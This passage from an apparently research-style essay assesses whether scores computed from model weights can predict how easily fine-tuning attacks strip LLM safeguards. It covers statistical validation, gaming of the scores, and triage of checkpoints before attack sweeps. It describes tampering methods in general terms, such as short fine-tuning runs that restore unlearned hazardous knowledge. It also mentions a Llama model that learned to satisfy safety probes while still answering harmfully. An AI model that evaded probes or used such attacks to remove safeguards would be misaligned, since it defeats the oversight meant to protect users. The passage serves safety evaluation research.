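At least one other score has been tested on many more models. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) computes a score from a checkpoint's weight changes and tests it on 300 checkpoints built from four starting models. The score's rank correlations with the success of prompt attacks range from 0.716 to 0.931, and the analysis includes tests that leave out one attack at a time. These results concern vulnerability to prompts, so they aren't evidence about durability, but similar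 tests of durability scores look feasible.

### Cheaper ways to make the same prediction

A score is worth computing only if it predicts better than what a developer already knows or can find out in a few minutes. FRAG has not clearly beaten a pruning label, and among models that still worked, CoFi was a worse predictor than accuracy measured before the attack.

The Geometric Fragility Score does better than one of these simple predictors, harmfulness before fine-tuning. That measure would not have singled out Gemma, which answered 2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, while two of the Qwen models answered none. But Gemma was the only model from its family in the test, so model family would have predicted the result just as well. Testing several Gemma models with different safety training could show whether the score predicts more than model family does.

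A short attack may be the hardest alternative for a fragility score to improve on. On a model with 14 billion parameters, FRAG takes about four minutes, while Chen and colleagues' shortest attack takes more than an hour. But Che and colleagues limited their fine-tuning attacks to 16 steps and 128 examples, and recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every unlearning method that had kept the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points.

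Unlike a score, a successful short attack also shows directly that the safeguard is fragile and puts an upper limit on $C(M)$. A score would have to add information about the models that survive short attacks.

### Developers who aim for a high score

If a good score lets developers skip an attack, they have a reason to improve the score by any means available. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a developer who simply maximised FRAG would choose the most damaged model. When FRP pruned 3% of the weights in a small Llama model's feed-forward layers, FRAG was 2.1 and usefulness was 0.408. When FRP pruned 10%, FRAG rose to 2.4, but usefulness fell to 0.143. Recovery also fell, from 0.037 to 0.026, so FRAG did move in the right direction.

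A limit on lost usefulness would prevent that, but not every problem. When researchers trained a Llama model to satisfy fixed probes, it learned to satisfy them while still giving harmful answers.

A score can mislead even when nobody games it, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest score partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.65 with true durability, both follow a bell curve, and a developer picks the best-scoring of 50 checkpoints. On average, that checkpoint will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on the score but only about 1.5 above it in durability. With a correlation of 0.08, its durability would be only about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean.

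Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple example of a prediction that fails when someone changes the measured quantity directly. For one kind of linear classifier, a formula based on the size of the weights can predict the error on new data. But multiplying all the weights by ten changes the predicted error without changing any classification. The formula works only because ordinary training links the size of the weights to the data.

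Function-preserving rescaling is the equivalent test for durability scores. Researchers could add rescaled copies of each model to the validation set and assign every copy the outcome of the easiest recovery among them, since an attacker can rescale a model too. They could also give a separate team the formula and ask it to produce fragile models that score well. If a serious attempt failed, the score would be a much more credible substitute for attacks.

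### How many models a test needs

The most quoted evidence for CoFi is a correlation of 0.65 across 11 checkpoints. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent models is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For $r = 0.65$ and $n = 11$, this gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.90, so the true relationship could be almost absent or very strong. Ataee and Triantafillou also report a rank correlation of 0.68 for the eight checkpoints that had not collapsed, but with so few models the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.94.

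These intervals are probably too narrow, because all the checkpoints are versions of the same Llama model. Related models tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. FRAG's 30 checkpoints come from only 10 pairs of method and model, each with three forget-set sizes. The table shows how much the interval depends on whether the three sizes count as separate evidence.

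| FRAG correlation | 30 independent checkpoints | 10 independent method–model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.78 (published) | −0.89 to −0.58 | −0.95 to −0.30 |
| −0.60 (recalculated) | −0.79 to −0.31 | −0.89 to +0.05 |

The true value is probably between those in the two columns. Che and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with their 65 models, which include eight checkpoints from each unlearning run, and decline to use their p-values for formal tests.

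A correlation also doesn't tell a developer how often the score will approve a fragile model. For that, the score needs a threshold, fixed before the test, and a count of its mistakes. If it clears none of $n$ independent fragile models, the 95% upper limit on its rate of false clearance is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a score misses fewer than 5% of fragile models, developers would need to test it on 59 fragile models with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take 299 models with no misses. Sixty checkpoints from one training run wouldn't count as 60 models, and the sample has to resemble the models that developers will later use the score on.

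A threshold just above Gemma's Geometric Fragility Score would have cleared none of the other four initially safe models. Even if someone had set that threshold in advance, four models would only show that the rate of false clearance is below 53%. And Gemma answered every harmful request after training on 10 examples, so in a sweep it would count as a fragile model that the score had cleared.

### The shortage of durable models

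Labelling every model fragile would pass the 59-model test, because no model would be labelled durable. It would also have been correct for all 21 models in the main TamperBench sweep, if a harmfulness score above 0.7 counts as failure. To be more useful than this blanket label, a score has to identify durable models correctly, and researchers have hardly any durable models to test it on.

The shortage also means that a score with a low error rate can clear mostly fragile models. Suppose one model in 100 is durable, and a score clears 90% of durable models and 5% of fragile ones. Among 10,000 models, it would clear 90 durable ones and 495 fragile ones, so only about 15% of the cleared models would be durable. For that share to reach 90%, the score could clear only about 0.1% of fragile models, and showing that it met this limit would take tests on around 3,000 fragile models with none cleared.

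Models that never learned the unwanted material could serve as durable examples. In the TOFU experiments, Chen and colleagues attacked Llama models trained without the biographies that the other models were made to unlearn. Extraction strength rose by an average of only 0.008 for the smaller model and 0.016 for the larger one, less than with any unlearning method. Chen and colleagues give no FRAG scores for these models, the most durable in the study, presumably because FRAG is designed to rate an edit to an existing model.

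Another option is to validate a score first against a weaker attacker, such as a customer of a fine-tuning service. Booster protected Qwen3-8B well and Llama-3-8B poorly against TamperBench's weak attack, so this threat model provides both durable and fragile cases. The score would still need a separate test for attackers who have the model's weights.

### The published scores against the requirements

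No published score has met all of these requirements. The table summarises the evidence for each one, with the effects of rescaling inferred from the formulas.

| Score | Models and attacks | Whole defence families left out | Better than a cheap predictor | Tested under pressure to score well | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | Two chat models, no sweep | No | Not shown | No | Score stays the same, recovery can change |
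| Distance | Image classifiers and 30 TOFU checkpoints, no sweep | No | No, a pruning label does better on TOFU | Partly: larger distance helped in classifiers, but noise also raises it | Fails |
| FRAG | 30 checkpoints in the main test, one attack configuration | Partly, FRP only | No, a pruning label does about as well | Partly: FRP resists better but costs usefulness | Fails unless the original model is rescaled too |
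| Geometric Fragility Score | Seven chat models, one kind of harmless training | No | Not shown, Gemma's name predicts as well | No | Score stays the same, recovery can change |
| CoFi | 11 checkpoints, one attack configuration | No | No, accuracy before the attack does better among working models | No | Fails |

Researchers could fill some of these gaps without running many new attacks. Hossain and colleagues have already run fine-tuning attacks of many different lengths on 42 models. For each model, the shortest successful attack would give a rough upper limit on the training needed for recovery. Researchers could compare that limit with VISAGE and, where a base version exists, the Geometric Fragility Score. The estimates would tend to be too high, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result rather than the shortest successful attack.

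## Using scores to decide which models to attack first

Even if a score can't replace attacks, it may still help a developer decide which models to attack first. A team with dozens of candidate checkpoints could score them all, run full attack sweeps on the most promising, and drop the rest. This use, called triage, needs much less proof that the score is accurate than replacing attacks would, because the team still attacks every model it might release.

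### The two kinds of error

A team that drops a durable checkpoint because its score was too low wastes research, but nobody outside the team is worse off. If a fragile checkpoint scores too high, the team wastes one attack sweep discovering the mistake. The high score is dangerous only if the team skips the attack because of it, since the team could then release a fragile model that it can't recall. The team should therefore attack every model due for release, however good its score.

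This protection disappears when the models are already public. Casper and colleagues want ways to evaluate the thousands of open-weight models on sharing platforms. If a platform attacks only the models that a score flags as fragile, people can still download the others, so a good score is in effect a clearance. The platform would have to attack a random sample of the unflagged models to estimate how many fragile ones the score misses.

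### Forty candidates and ten sweeps

Suppose a team has 40 candidate checkpoints. At 320 runs each, sweeping them all takes 12,800 runs, while sweeping only the ten with the best scores takes 3,200. If four of the 40 are durable and each has an independent 80% chance of making the top ten, the chance of losing at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

However, the team may need only one durable model, and the chance of losing all four is $0.2^4$, or about 0.2%.

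The table shows how these chances change with a weaker score, assuming that scores and durability both follow bell curves and that the durable models are the top tenth by durability.

| Correlation between score and durability | Chance that each durable model makes the cut | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 80% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 0.65 | 72% | 73% | 0.6% |
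| 0.30 | 44% | 96% | 10% |
| 0 (random choice) | 25% | 99.6% | 32% |

CoFi's headline correlation is 0.65, and FRAG's correlation has a strength of 0.30 when recalculated without the FRP checkpoints. Even the weaker correlation would be useful to a team that needs one good model. The team could also compensate for a weak score by sweeping more checkpoints. With a correlation of 0.30, sweeping the top 20 would reduce the chance of missing all four durable models from 10% to about 0.7%, and would still require only half as many sweeps as testing every checkpoint.

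The assumption that the four models make the cut independently is optimistic. They might all come from the same defence method, and a score that underrates one would probably underrate the others. In the extreme case, either all four make the cut or none do. The chance of losing at least one then falls from 59% to 20%, but the chance of losing all four rises from 0.2% to 20%. This could happen with FRAG if the durable checkpoints all had dense updates, which FRAG can't rank.

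A team can reduce this risk by running the attack sweep on at least one checkpoint from each defence family, whatever its score, and on a few low-scoring checkpoints chosen at random. The random checkpoints also show how often a low score is wrong, which the team couldn't learn by attacking only high-scoring models.

The model that does best in the ten sweeps may have done so partly by luck, so it needs further attacks with new seeds and settings. Repeating its sweep with five seeds would take 1,600 runs, a sixth of the 9,600 that triage saved.

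### A short attack as the first filter

The main alternative to a fragility score is a few steps of fine-tuning. A team could run this short attack on every candidate model and save the full sweep of attacks for those whose safeguards hold.

Short attacks can be very effective. Che and colleagues scored unlearned models on a scale where 1 means that a model does no better than guessing on questions about hazardous knowledge and has lost no general ability. The best model, made with a circuit-breaking method, scored 0.96. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 26%, but the most effective tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. The study's fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 16 steps.

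Short attacks can also distinguish between models whose safeguards look the same beforehand, as the 100-example test by Guo and colleagues did with two Llama versions. Meta's ordinary chat model ended up between the two, at 75.4%, which suggests that the smaller amount of extra safety training made the model more fragile.

Excluding models based on a short attack is also safer than excluding them based on a score, which can lead the team to drop a durable model without anyone having damaged its safeguard. If 16 steps of permitted training remove a safeguard and leave the model useful, the safeguard isn't durable, and the team can drop the model with little risk of losing a good one. Noisy grading could still cause a mistake, but the team can easily repeat such a short run. The short attack mostly errs by letting fragile models through, and the full sweep is meant to catch them.

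The difference in computation between a score and a short attack is smaller than it might seem. The table below gives a rough estimate, assuming 50-token prompts, 300-token training examples, and that training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as reading one.

| Test | What it involves | Equivalent number of tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric Fragility Score | 1,000 prompts through two models | 100,000 |
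| Short attack | 16 steps of 16 examples, then 100 graded answers | 265,000 |
| Full sweep | 320 runs averaging 333 steps, before grading | 1.5 billion |

TamperBench's runs would average 333 steps if its search chose each of the six permitted run lengths equally often. On these assumptions, the short attack takes less than three times as much arithmetic as the score, and the sweep takes thousands of times as much as either. A team could run eight short attacks, with different data and learning rates, on each of the 40 candidates using about 5% as much training as a single sweep.

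Surviving a short attack is weak evidence of durability. Hossain and colleagues found that Booster protected Qwen3-8B against their weak attack but not the strong one. A team should also run its short attacks on an undefended model, because attacks that fail there too can't be used to filter models.

Models that no longer work can also pass the filter. In Che and colleagues' study, TAR was the only method that mostly resisted the short attacks. Just one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. But the TAR model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, a test of written conversation, while the original Llama model scored 0.78. The team should therefore check general ability before attacking, and include questions that need written answers.

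### Giving more training to the survivors

Testing every model briefly and then concentrating on the survivors resembles successive halving, a standard method for choosing training settings. In this method, described in *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), every candidate gets a small budget, the worse half is discarded, and the rest get more training, repeating until one remains.

The difficulty is deciding how early to discard. If two candidates will end with errors $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, an early comparison is sure to be right only once each candidate's current error is within

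$$\frac{\nu_2 - \nu_1}{2}$$

of its final value. Slow training and closely matched candidates both call for longer runs. With a fixed budget, the tester must choose between trying many candidates briefly and trying a few for longer.

Discarding a checkpoint early is less risky than discarding a training run early. A training run that starts badly may do well later, but if a checkpoint's safeguard fails after 16 steps, its results at step 1,000 don't matter, because an attacker can stop at step 16. A team would be right to drop Gemma, for example, once 10 harmless examples had broken its safeguard.

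The difficulty remains when choosing among attacks on one checkpoint. A tester could run 64 configurations for 16 steps each, then the most damaging quarter for 64 steps, the most damaging quarter of those for 256, and the most damaging one for 1,024. Each round takes 1,024 steps, so the search takes 4,096 in total. TamperBench's 40 trials per attack would take about 13,300 steps on average.

This search could easily discard the attack that broke TAR, which used a 100-step warmup. After 16 steps, its learning rate would be only 16% of its peak, so it would probably look weaker than an attack without warmup. The tester would keep the more aggressive attacks, the kind that made TAR's training unstable, and might conclude that the safeguard was durable.

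Hyperband deals with this by running several versions of the search, from one that discards most candidates early to one that gives every candidate the full budget. Li and colleagues found it 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian search methods on a range of machine-learning problems, though none involved attacks on safeguards. The method is worth trying in TamperBench, which uses a Bayesian search, but at least some slow-starting attacks would have to run to the end.

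### Where a score could still help

Using scores to decide which models to attack first would save the most when the models are very large. Full fine-tuning with AdamW typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with 2 bytes to run the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that is 6.4 terabytes instead of 0.8. However, LoRA avoids most of the extra memory, and Hossain and colleagues have already used it to attack a 70-billion-parameter model. The Geometric Fragility Score has been computed only for models with up to 32 billion parameters, so it hasn't yet been tested on the models where it would save the most.

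A score might also help a developer who saves hundreds of versions of a model during one training run. The developer could score every version and attack a version whenever its score changed sharply. Comparing versions of one model avoids the differences in depth and architecture that can distort comparisons between model families. But most of the published evidence for the Geometric Fragility Score comes from comparing different models, and Lee and colleagues call for tests that keep the base model fixed.

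Using scores to choose which attack to run first is harder to justify. On TamperBench's models, always starting with the most damaging form of jailbreak-tuning would be right two thirds of the time. A score would have to beat that rate, and even then the gain would be small, because ordinary fine-tuning does almost as much damage.

Testers can probably save more by finding attacks that duplicate each other. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the results of 11 attacks on 65 models. Fine-tuning on biology text followed its own pattern, though, so a tester couldn't safely replace it with prompts or pruning.

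A score could also flag a collapsed model before anyone attacks it, as CoFi does, but a general benchmark can do the same job.

A score may be most promising as an addition to a short attack. Researchers who automate the design of neural networks have tried similar scores, called "zero-cost proxies", to predict how well a network will perform before anyone trains it. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that these scores often take less than five seconds to compute but may be unreliable, especially when there are many possible designs. It describes a growing view that they are "weak learners" that work best when combined with other methods.

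In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) tested 13 such scores on 28 tasks. They found that the scores had biases, such as depending on the size of the network's building blocks, much as the Geometric Fragility Score can depend on a model's depth. Still, adding all 13 to the search's prediction models improved predictions by up to 42%.

Che and colleagues tested how well the results of four other attacks predict the result of the worst prompt attack. The correlation was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. An equivalent test for durability would take models that had survived a short attack and check whether a score helps predict which of them will fail a full sweep. A similar improvement could be useful if the score takes only a minute to compute, but nobody has shown that a durability score provides it.

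### Positions on how to use scores

Lee and colleagues offer their score as a "complement" to refusal tests. They suggest considering it together with how harmful a model is before fine-tuning when choosing among checkpoints that start out safe, which is close to triage. They also warn that attackers could use a score to choose their targets. For now, this would help attackers little, since every model in the main TamperBench sweep was fragile and they could just choose the most capable one.

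*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* has a more ambitious aim, a shift "from reactive red-teaming to predictive diagnostics". It proposes estimating the risk before fine-tuning, watching for movement in the sensitive directions during training, and measuring the damage afterwards. This could suit a company that adapts a model for an innocent purpose, because the company controls the training and can stop it. It is much less useful against an attacker, who would ignore the warnings or choose data that does more damage. The paper's Overlap Score is computed after fine-tuning, so it could save only the work of grading answers.

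Casper and colleagues describe tests with tampering attacks as necessary for assessing the real-world risks of open-weight models. They worry that without common tests, developers will have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A rule that accepted a good score in place of an attack could strengthen that incentive.

Their position still allows triage. They say that nobody yet knows which attack configurations are necessary and which are redundant, and they want a way to evaluate many models that balances efficiency with thoroughness. They suggest, among other things, using provenance tools, some of which can infer from a model's weights which model it descends from. If an attack broke one model, a platform could test that model's descendants first, without computing a durability score.
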